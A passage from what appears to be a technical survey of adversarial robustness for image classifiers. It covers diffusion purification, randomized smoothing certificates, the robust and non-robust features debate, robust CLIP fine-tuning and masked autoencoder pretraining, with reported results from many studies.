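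For speech, most of the effect may come from the added noise. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) compares a full diffusion purifier with one that only adds noise, in a system that checks a speaker's identity. The two had similar error rates under attack. Yuezhang and Wei found that the noising stage hardly shrinks anything, so either speech behaves differently from images or the noise mainly made the attack harder to compute. A test with known noise could distinguish these explanations.

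In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) purified images with deterministic file-compression software, which removed randomness as a factor. They compared versions trained only to stay close to the original with versions also trained to produce realistic detail. On ImageNet, training for realism raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under attacks of size 4/255 from 26.68% to 39.00% with one program and from 16.30% to 34.50% with another. They also replaced the software's gradients with those of a network trained to imitate it, and concluded that gradient masking did not explain the difference.

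Räber and colleagues credit the realism itself, because realistic images stay within the range of images the classifier was trained on. Yuezhang and Wei's results with FID are evidence against realism as a general explanation. The two accounts could still be compatible if the more realistic programs also shrink differences between nearby images more strongly, but neither group measured that. Most of Räber and colleagues' attacks ran for only ten steps, so longer attacks might narrow the gap.

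*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that purifiers resemble one another. Perturbations computed through one diffusion purifier often fooled systems with other purifiers, including simple filters and image compression, even though the attacker had no access to those systems. This weakens the case for relying on secret or randomly chosen defences, as MagNet did in 2017. The transfer would also follow from the shrinkage account if different purifiers remove the same off-manifold changes and let the same on-manifold ones through, though Wang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

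## Denoisers that give a guarantee: randomized smoothing

DiffPure classifies an image after a single draw of noise, and any estimate of its robustness depends on how strong the attack is. Randomized smoothing also adds noise, but it classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. The share of votes for that label gives a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation can change the prediction, whatever attack is used.

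Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues proposed randomized smoothing as a provable defence, but the radius they guaranteed was smaller than necessary. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the votes alone.

### The vote and its radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier, and let ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every colour value. The smoothed classifier g is

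g(x) = the class that f(x + ε) returns with the highest probability

If the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, then g returns the same class for every perturbed image whose L2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.33, so R is about 1.16.

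The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x. Perturbing the image by δ moves the cloud by δ, but if δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The base classifier then receives nearly the same mix of images, so the vote cannot change much.

Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier with a given p_A loses votes fastest. Its decision boundary is flat and at right angles to δ. In the example, 99% of the cloud lies on the correct side, so the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from x, a distance of 1.16. Moving the image 0.5 towards the boundary reduces the vote to 91%, and moving it 1.16 reduces the vote to 50%, where the label can change.

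Any perturbation δ can change Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ. This limit holds for any input and any size of perturbation, whereas the contractive penalty constrains derivatives only at the training images. It holds even if the base classifier's output changes abruptly or has zero gradient, because averaging over the noise smooths the output. It also applies in every direction, including those along the data manifold, where purification offers no protection.

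Random noise can give a worst-case guarantee, even though training with noise helped so little against chosen perturbations, because the noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194, almost 170 times the certified radius in the example.

### Counting the votes

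Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to pick the likely top class, then 100,000 new ones to find a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence. It uses this bound for p_A and 1 minus the bound for p_B, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If the bound is one half or less, the program abstains.

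Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the radius is 3.2σ.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate, which needs only about 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds. But an attacker can bring the vote close to a tie with a perturbation just inside the radius, which makes the program likely to abstain.

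A wrong label can also have a large certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of test images that get the correct label with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet images and reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at 3.0. A perturbation of L2 size 1.0 can change one pixel value from its minimum to its maximum, or 1,000 values by 8/255 each.

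### A denoiser in front of the classifier

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier recognises noisy images, which ordinary classifiers do badly. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) got a certified accuracy of 4% at radius 0.5 from a ResNet-50 trained on clean images. They then put a denoiser in front of the network instead of retraining it. Lecuyer and colleagues had already tried putting denoising autoencoders in front of a classifier, mainly to speed up training, but they also fine-tuned the classifier.

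Gu and Rigazio tested this arrangement in 2014, but here the denoiser has an easier task. It only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added at a known strength, rather than a perturbation that an attacker designed. Attacking the denoiser and classifier together cannot break the certificate, because the theorem treats the pair as one base classifier.

The denoiser raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%, still well below that of a network trained on noise. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues found that squared pixel error did worse than a stability loss, which trains the denoiser so that the classifier gives the denoised image the same label as the clean one. Liao and colleagues had used a similar idea for a denoiser that later attacks defeated, but within randomized smoothing it became a way to enlarge a proven radius.

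The method also works without access to the classifier's weights. When Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser with substitute classifiers, certified accuracy was 31%. They used this version to certify predictions from commercial image-recognition services, including Google's and Amazon's.

### Diffusion models as one-step denoisers

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier and trained neither. The only adjustment was to match the noise to the diffusion model's. Diffusion models scale down pixel values slightly when they add noise, so the method multiplies the noisy image by √α, with α chosen so that (1 − α)/α = σ², and then runs the denoiser once. It reached 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, about 14 points above the best earlier result.

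Running the denoiser once gave higher accuracy than running the full random process that generates images. A single step approximates the average of the possible clean images, which is blurry but mostly faithful. The full process adds sharp details that sometimes turn the object into something else. A sampler that adds no fresh noise avoided much of this problem and was more accurate than the single step on CIFAR-10, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per image.

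Part of Carlini and colleagues' gain over Salman and colleagues came from a stronger classifier, pretrained on extra data. With it, they reached 63.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5. With a classifier trained without extra data, they reached 55.7%, compared with 41% for Salman and colleagues' method. The better denoiser therefore probably helped too, though the classifiers' architectures also differed.

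Training a denoiser on many noise levels improved its results even at a single level. At σ = 0.5, a classifier recognised 60.1% of CIFAR-10 images cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level, and 72.3% when the denoiser was trained on the full range of noise levels.

### Denoising inside the encoder

A separate denoiser may be unnecessary if the encoder learns to ignore noise. In *Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022) used the 2008 method with a modern network. They added Gaussian noise to every pixel, hid 75% of the image's patches, and trained an encoder and decoder to reconstruct the whole clean image. Ordinary masked autoencoders hide patches without adding noise. After this training, they discarded the decoder and fine-tuned the encoder with labels on noisy images.

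Rifai and colleagues objected in 2011 that a denoising autoencoder's decoder can remove the noise while the encoder's features remain unstable. Wu and colleagues kept the decoder small so that the encoder had to remove more of the noise. Their certificates cover the encoder and one output layer, but not the decoder.

The larger model had a certified accuracy of 73.6% at radius 0.5 and 27.5% at 3.0. Pretraining explains only part of this accuracy, because fine-tuning also trained the model to make consistent predictions across noisy copies of the same input. A smaller network trained with that consistency loss but without pretraining had reached 50% and 17% at the same radii.

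Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained an encoder without reconstructing pixels. The encoder learned to give similar representations to copies of an image with slightly different amounts of the same noise, and different representations to different images. After fine-tuning, its certified accuracy on ImageNet was on average 5.3% higher than that of Carlini and colleagues' method, and inference took about 85 times less computation.

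Another approach keeps the diffusion model and adapts the classifier to the diffusion model's errors. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) did this with what is in effect adversarial training. They searched for noise that made the denoised image especially hard to classify, then fine-tuned the classifier on those images.

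The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, using the best noise level for each radius.

| Study | Base classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Trained on noisy images | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Salman and colleagues | Trained denoiser, ordinary classifier | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | Diffusion model, ordinary classifier | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
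| Wu and colleagues | Denoising masked autoencoder | 73.6 | 64.6 | 53.7 | 41.5 | 27.5 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Diffusion model, adapted classifier | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

The last two rows are effectively tied, because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested 100 images, which gives a standard error of 4 to 5 points. Their comparison with a plain diffusion denoiser is more informative, because it used the same kind of classifier. Adapting the classifier raised certified accuracy from 62% to 74% at radius 0.5 and from 13% to 29% at radius 3.0. Fine-tuning on images denoised from ordinary random noise gave 68% and 22%, so about half of the gain came from choosing the hard cases.

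### Noise, norms and computing time

More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the image. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results show the trade-off (accuracy in per cent):

| σ | Unperturbed images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

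The classifier alone gets 88.6% of clean images right. The zeros occur because even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited radius, which is at most 0.8 with 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25.

Choosing σ separately for each image would help, but a perturbation might then change the chosen σ, so the original theorem would no longer apply. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a certificate remains valid as long as σ is constant within its radius. They choose σ with a second smoothed classifier, which also has a certified radius, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. This improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.0 by 17.1% relative to earlier methods, and increased computation on CIFAR-10 by about 60%. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), smoothing still certifies only small perturbations and reduces ordinary accuracy.

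The guarantee is much weaker when the limit is on the change to each colour value. If every value in an ImageNet photograph changes by the same amount, the L2 size of the change is 388 times that amount. A certified radius of 1.0 therefore guarantees robustness only to changes of about 0.66/255 per value. Adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers reach robust accuracies above 50% at a limit of 4/255, which would require a certified radius of 6.1. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be about 1.6, more than the range from black to white. Non-Gaussian noise gives guarantees for other norms.

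Computing time is another obstacle. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with 100,000 noisy copies each, takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace the noisy copies with one pass through the network and a linear approximation of how its features respond to noise, which is up to 494 times faster on small devices. But their confidence bound accounts only for errors in sampling from the approximation, not for errors in the approximation itself, so their certified accuracies are not directly comparable with those in the table.

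### A guarantee for the representation

All these certificates are for labels. In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) certify the representation instead, which is closer to what Rifai and colleagues wanted in 2011. Xia and colleagues scale each representation to length 1 and define the smoothed encoder f̂(x) as the average of f(x + ε) over the noise ε. They measure closeness with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

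Let c be the average cosine similarity between the features of noisy copies of x and those of x itself, and let S = (1 + c)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. For any perturbed image x′ within L2 distance d of x,

cosine similarity of f̂(x′) and f(x) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − d/σ) − 1

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than d/σ. Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹, so it turns a value back into a probability. The argument is the same as for votes, because S is also an average over Gaussian noise of a quantity between 0 and 1.

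If σ = 0.5 and c = 0.9, then S = 0.95. The guaranteed similarity is 0.75 for a perturbation of size 0.25 and 0.5 for one of size 0.49.

The guarantee covers the similarity between the smoothed features of the perturbed image and the ordinary features of the clean one. It does not by itself ensure that the label stays the same. A cosine similarity of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, which may be enough to change what a later layer does. For tasks such as picking the best caption from a list, Xia and colleagues derive a separate radius for the choice itself, which grows with the best caption's lead over the others. There is no such radius for a chatbot that writes text from the features, so its answer could still change.

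Ordinary encoders gave weak certificates here too, so Xia and colleagues added a small denoiser before the encoder and a network after it to correct the features. For CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, the average radius for a similarity of 0.5 rose from 0.101 to 0.455 at σ = 0.5. They trained these additions on images from the same 50 ImageNet classes they used for testing, so the radii may be smaller for other kinds of images.

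They also attacked the whole system, including the denoiser. With perturbations of L2 size 1, the attack never pushed CLIP's similarity down to 0.5, although the certificates covered only 0.8% of images even at the smaller size of 0.75. At size 8, similarity stayed above 0.5 for just 5.4% of images. The features were therefore more stable against this attack than the certificates guaranteed, but a stronger attack might narrow the gap.

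## Robust and non-robust features

Vincent and colleagues (2008) called a representation robust if it stayed almost the same when part of the input was destroyed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) instead called a feature robust if it still predicts the label under the worst allowed perturbation. They argued that ordinary classifiers are easy to fool partly because they learn patterns that really predict the label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse.

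### Three definitions

Suppose there are two classes, with label y = 1 or y = −1. A feature here is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst allowed perturbation δ of each image:

average of [ minimum of y·f(x + δ) over all allowed δ ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

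A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second, even with γ = 0.

For example, let each of 784 pixels equal 0.1y, where y is the label, plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. A single pixel matches the label's sign 54% of the time. The average of all the pixels is 0.1y plus noise with standard deviation 0.036, so it matches the label's sign 99.7% of the time, and its usefulness after scaling is 0.94. Shifting every pixel by 0.2 against the label changes the 0.1y to −0.1y and the usefulness to −0.94. Random changes of the same size would hardly move the average.

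Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, robust or not. Adversarial training penalises it for relying on features that a perturbation can make negatively correlated with the label.

### A dataset with only robust features

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by changing the training images but not the training method. They started with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. For each training image x, they picked another at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust classifier's last hidden layer gave nearly the same output as for x. They then gave the adjusted image x's label. Anything in the adjusted image that the robust classifier doesn't use comes from the random starting image, so it is unrelated to the label.

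They then trained new networks in the ordinary way and tested them on real images. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the L2 size of the perturbation in the last two columns.

| Training | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, images matched to a robust classifier | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary, images matched to an ordinary classifier | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
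| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |

Ordinary training gave a fairly robust network when the images contained mainly what a robust classifier uses. The control in the third row rules out the matching procedure as the cause. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps did not lower the robust accuracy much further. The data therefore affect whether ordinary training produces a robust network, but at perturbation size 0.5 the new network had less than a third of the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network.

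### Mislabelled images that teach the right labels

The labels in the other dataset look wrong to a person. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image by an L2 distance of at most 0.5 so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class t, and then relabelled it as t. They made one version in which t was random and another in which t was always the next class in the list, so that every picture of a dog was labelled "frog".

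Networks trained on these images were 63.3% accurate on clean, correctly labelled test images when the training targets were random, and 43.7% accurate when the targets were shifted. Guessing would give 10%. On a version of ImageNet with its classes merged into nine groups, the accuracies were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The shifted version is the harder test because a network that learned from what people see in the images would call a test dog a frog and score below chance. Only the perturbation linked the training images to the correct meaning of "frog", so it must contain a pattern that also occurs in images of real frogs.

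If networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, that would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, as Szegedy and colleagues had found. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted dataset. The architectures that learned more from it were also fooled more often by adversarial examples made for the original classifier.

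### Leakage, bugs and shortcuts

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several published replies, Goh (2019) found that robust features explain part of the random-label result. For example, a robust feature might be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the perturbation might be able to move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out uncorrelated with the label, but each perturbation pushes it slightly towards the new label, and a network can learn from this faint correlation. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-label images using only ten provably robust features, and it got 23.5% of clean test images right. Training on the shifted-label images instead gave 6.81%, which is below chance. The 43.7% accuracy from shifted labels is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% from random labels.

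*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some perturbations contain nothing to learn. Nakkiran searched for changes that fooled one classifier while ten others, trained separately, still gave the correct answer. With changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, these perturbations fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary perturbations fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment, training on his perturbations gave 2.5% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 23.7% for ordinary ones.

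Nakkiran also built a problem in which the data have no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white, with a little noise around pixel values of −1 or 1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a deep network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including wrong ones, changes of 0.01 per pixel altered its predictions on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, so its weakness came from overfitting.

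His other objection is to the definition. For any robust feature, there is a function that agrees with it on all real images but differs on inputs very close to them. That function counts as useful and non-robust, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. Ilyas and colleagues had already conceded that their definitions do not exactly capture the intuitive idea, and they relied on the experiments for the stronger claim.

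Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted in *Discussion and Author Responses* that adversarial examples can also come from faults such as overfitting. They claimed that fixing such faults would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. The shifted-label result supports this more modest claim, and none of these replies refutes it. These experiments don't show how much of an ordinary network's weakness comes from each source.

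In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised classification. They built two versions of CIFAR-10, a robust dataset matched to a robust classifier and a non-robust dataset matched to an ordinary one. They trained encoders on each in four ways: with labels, by filling in hidden patches, as diffusion models, and by contrastive learning, which gives altered copies of an image similar representations. To measure how useful each encoder's features were, they divided the accuracy of a linear classifier on those features by the accuracy obtained with the original images. The lowest of the four fractions was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one.

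Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This is unsurprising, at least for a denoiser, because losing a faint pattern adds almost nothing to the pixel error, whereas a classifier gains from any pattern that predicts the label. But the other encoders aren't robust either, because they have non-robust features of their own, which transfer just as poorly.

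They also retested ordinary training on robust datasets, using AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 18.93% at an L2 size of 0.5, close to the original 21.85%. It was 12.37% with changes of 4/255 per colour value, a harder test because such a change can have an L2 size of 0.87. With contrastive learning, it was only 0.23%. The first experiment of 2019 therefore holds up for supervised networks at small perturbations, but training on a robust dataset does not produce a robust network with every training method.

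### What adversarial training gives up

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out a case that can be solved on paper, with two Gaussian classes that differ only in their means. The best ordinary classifier weights each direction by the class mean divided by the variance, so it relies heavily on thin directions. Adversarial training with an L2 limit, in a slightly relaxed form, learns the same means but replaces each variance v with a larger one:

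v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where λ depends on the perturbation limit and is large when the limit is small.

The thin streak of data from the earlier examples has variance 1 along it and 0.0001 across it. Suppose the class means are at ±1 along the streak and ±0.02 across it. The direction across the streak is a useful but non-robust feature. Classifying by it alone gives the right label 97.7% of the time, but shifting each class by 0.04 toward the other swaps their means in this direction.

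The ordinary classifier has a weight of 1 along the streak and 200 across it. If 1/λ is 0.01, adversarial training raises the variances to about 1.02 and 0.011, and the weights become 0.98 and 1.8. A shift of 0.04 across the streak changes the ordinary classifier's score by 8, enough to reverse the sign of its average score of 5. The same shift changes the robust classifier's score by only 0.07, and its average score is about 1.02. Accuracy on clean data falls from 98.7% to 85%, because the robust classifier hardly uses the direction across the streak, which is the more informative one.

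Adding Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 to the data, as in the denoising example, would have nearly the same effect on the variances.

### Recovering images from robust features

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tried to invert a robust network's representation to see what the network represents. They changed the pixels of a starting image until the last hidden layer gave nearly the same output as for a target image.

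When an image's pixels were adjusted to bring its representation close to a target image's, the result with an ordinary ImageNet network still looked like the starting image. With an adversarially trained network, the result resembled the target, even when starting from random noise and for kinds of objects that were not in the training data. When the researchers limited how far the pixels could move, the ordinary network's representation still got close to the target's, but the robust network's did so only when the limit was far larger than the perturbations used in training.

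Individual features also became easier to interpret. Changing an image to increase the activation of one feature in the robust network produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes, whereas doing the same with an ordinary network mostly produced meaningless texture.

Unlike in an autoencoder, training involved no decoder or reconstruction error, so the invertibility was a by-product. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) added a simple decoder to an already trained robust encoder. They got better reconstructions than with a standard encoder and used the resulting autoencoder to denoise images. This reversed the approach of 2008, when denoising was the training task and was meant to produce stable features.

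The robust ResNet-50 classified 57.90% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the ordinary one. Under adversarial perturbations of L2 size 3, its accuracy was 35.16%, compared with 0.13% for the ordinary one. With the nine merged groups, the drop in clean accuracy was smaller, from 98.01% to 92.39%. Fine distinctions between similar classes may depend more on non-robust features.

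### Why robust gradients look like images

When the gradient of a classifier's output with respect to the pixels is displayed as an image, it looks like noise for an ordinary network and roughly traces the object for a robust one. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found this both in networks trained adversarially and in networks trained with a gradient penalty. In one Swin transformer, the loss gradient was also much smaller after adversarial training, with an average L1 norm of 37, compared with 3,892 after ordinary training.

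Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the appearance by robustness off the data manifold. Their argument starts from a small random perturbation u with standard deviation σ in each pixel. As in the earlier derivations, the average squared change in the output f is about σ²‖∇f‖². If only the off-manifold part of u is kept, the average square is σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. Hence

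off-manifold share of the squared change = ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

If a classifier ignores noise that moves an image off the data manifold, its gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold, so following the gradient changes the image in the ways that real images vary.

It remains to explain why training should remove the off-manifold part, since a gradient penalty treats all directions alike. The penalty splits into two pieces:

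λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖∇f_on‖² + λ‖∇f_off‖²

Reducing the on-manifold component makes the classes harder to tell apart, which increases the classification loss. If the data lie on the manifold, reducing the off-manifold component does not increase this loss.

Rifai and colleagues made the same argument for the contractive autoencoder in 2011, with reconstruction error in place of the classification loss. This changes which variation the model keeps, because a classifier can discard variation that a decoder needs, such as the slant of a digit. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish the data manifold from a signal manifold, which contains only variation relevant to the label, and prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier lie on the signal manifold. When they added an irrelevant letter "A" to MNIST images, an ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit,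 and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

One study on CIFAR-10 estimated the manifold's directions with an autoencoder and trained networks with gradient penalties, randomized smoothing and adversarial training, each at many strengths. With little regularisation, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. As the strength increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. Beyond some point, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. The networks' gradients looked most like the score from a diffusion model at intermediate strengths.

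This is close to what the contractive penalty was meant to achieve, and it appeared with all three methods. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces this result, and that the score is only a proxy for an ideal classifier's gradient. Their account also does not fit well with the mislabelled images. An autoencoder finds the directions in which images vary most, so it would treat the direction across the thin streak as off-manifold even when that direction predicts the label. Suppressing it would then reduce accuracy after all.

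### Robust CLIP encoders

*Robust CLIP* (2024) makes an encoder robust without the labels that the classifiers discussed so far needed. Larger systems such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo process images with CLIP, an image-and-caption encoder, and connect it to a language model. They keep the encoder's weights fixed, so a perturbation that distorts its output affects every later step.

The method, called FARE, starts from the original encoder f₀ and fine-tunes a copy f:

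minimise over the weights of f the average of [ maximum of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖² over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Each training step searches for the input perturbation that moves the representation furthest from the original, then updates the model to reduce that distance. This is adversarial training with a representation as the target instead of a label.

FARE is also a strict version of the 2008 goal for denoising autoencoders, that a damaged input should give nearly the same representation as the intact one. It uses the worst damage within a limit instead of random damage, and compares representations instead of reconstructed pixels. The fixed targets f₀(x) prevent the encoder from giving every image the same output, which the decoder prevented in the contractive autoencoder.

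The two objectives also weight directions differently. At the start of fine-tuning, when f equals f₀, the FARE loss for perturbations with a small L2 limit ε would be about ε² times the largest squared singular value of the Jacobian, whereas the contractive penalty is the sum of all the squared singular values. For the encoder with one singular value of 2 and 783 of 0.1, removing the small ones would cut the contractive penalty by about two thirds and leave this estimate of the FARE loss unchanged.

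An encoder cannot always copy the original representation exactly. Suppose one number in f₀(x) is 1 or −1 depending on a faint pattern that a perturbation can reverse. An encoder that reproduces this number has a squared error of 4 under attack, while one that always outputs 0 has a squared error of 1. In theory, FARE therefore removes non-robust features from the representation and keeps the robust ones.

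The earlier method, TeCoA, fine-tuned CLIP to classify perturbed ImageNet images correctly, using class names as text. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes FARE as a remedy for TeCoA's overfitting because FARE does not depend on the text encoder. *Robust CLIP* trained encoders for perturbation limits of 2/255 and 4/255. When the 4/255 encoder replaced LLaVA's original one, LLaVA resisted an attack and still gave high-quality output, and its language model needed no retraining. However, FARE does not guarantee robustness, unlike the 2026 certificates for CLIP's smoothed features.

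*Quality Text, Robust Vision* again uses text to guide the adversarial fine-tuning, but the text is richer than TeCoA's class templates. The aim is to make CLIP more robust on classes it has not been specifically trained on.

### Diffusion representations in adversarial training

A related method from February 2026 took its target from a denoiser. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) began with the strongest existing recipe, adversarial training with millions of added images generated by a diffusion model. They thought the diffusion model's internal representation might also help.

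During training, a frozen diffusion model receives the clean image with a little noise added, while the classifier receives the perturbed image. A small extra network maps the classifier's representation to the activations in the diffusion model's middle layers, and the loss decreases as the cosine similarity between the two increases. The diffusion model is used only during training, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

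The table shows ImageNet accuracy in per cent for two architectures, with the robust figures from AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Adversarial training | ConvNeXt: clean | ConvNeXt: robust | ViT: clean | ViT: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 71.91 | 49.40 | 73.75 | 51.62 |
| With diffusion representations | 74.53 | 51.77 | 76.23 | 52.95 |
| With synthetic images | 74.40 | 54.34 | 74.67 | 54.88 |
| With both | 76.30 | 56.42 | 76.86 | 55.53 |

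Synthetic images raised robust accuracy more than the representations did, but raised clean accuracy no more. For the ConvNeXt, the gain from using both was nearly the sum of the separate gains, so the two are not simply substitutes. On CIFAR-10, the representations raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points without synthetic images, but by only about half a point with 20 million of them on a slightly different network. Clean accuracy rose every time, so some of the clean accuracy usually lost in making a network robust can be kept.

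Huang and colleagues also measured how many directions of the representation the classifier uses. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with adversarial training alone needed 14 principal components to keep 99% of its clean accuracy, while one trained with the diffusion target as well needed 42. When they added components one by one, accuracy on perturbed images first rose and then fell. This suggests that perturbations act disproportionately through the minor components, along which the representation varies least.

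The diffusion representation is only mildly robust by itself. A linear classifier on top of it, tested with fixed noise, withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network but was much less robust than an adversarially trained one. Adversarially fine-tuning the diffusion encoder gave 55.76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, less than the 57.71% from using its representation as a target for another network.

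Huang and colleagues tested whether noisy inputs alone explain the benefit by training the same encoder architecture to classify noisy images and using that encoder as the target instead. With a million synthetic images, robust accuracy fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the 63.35% without any target. This agrees with the 2010 finding that restoring clean digits worked better than just adding corrupted ones to the training data.

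## Masked autoencoders and joint-embedding models

The methods for making CLIP robust and for using diffusion representations both start from a pretrained encoder, so it matters which changes the encoder learns to ignore during pretraining. Self-supervised pretraining, which makes its own targets from unlabelled data, takes two main forms for images. A masked autoencoder fills in the hidden parts of an image. A joint-embedding model gives similar representations to two altered versions of an image, without reconstructing pixels.

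### Masking patches instead of pixels

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapted the masking corruption of 2008 to large networks. The method divides a photograph into 196 square patches and hides 75% of them at random. An encoder and decoder learn to predict the missing pixels by minimizing squared error.

The encoder is a vision transformer, which takes an image as a set of patches with known positions, so it can be given just the 49 visible ones. The decoder also gets placeholders that mark the missing patches, whereas in the 2008 denoising autoencoder nothing distinguished a masked pixel from a black one. When He and colleagues gave the placeholders to the encoder too, the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier on its features fell from 73.5% to 59.6%. This is probably because the encoder was trained on inputs with placeholders but then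 used on complete images, which have none.

The masked autoencoder's loss counts only the hidden patches, as in the full-emphasis version of the 2010 denoising autoencoder. The model hides much more of its input than language models such as BERT, which typically hides 15% of the words, because neighbouring patches are often enough to fill a small gap in a photograph. Accuracy with a linear classifier rose from 54.6% at low masking rates to 73.5% when 75% of the patches were hidden. The masking rate mattered much less when He and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network. Any rate from 40% to 80% worked well, and accuracy reached 84.9%, compared with 82.5% without pretraining.

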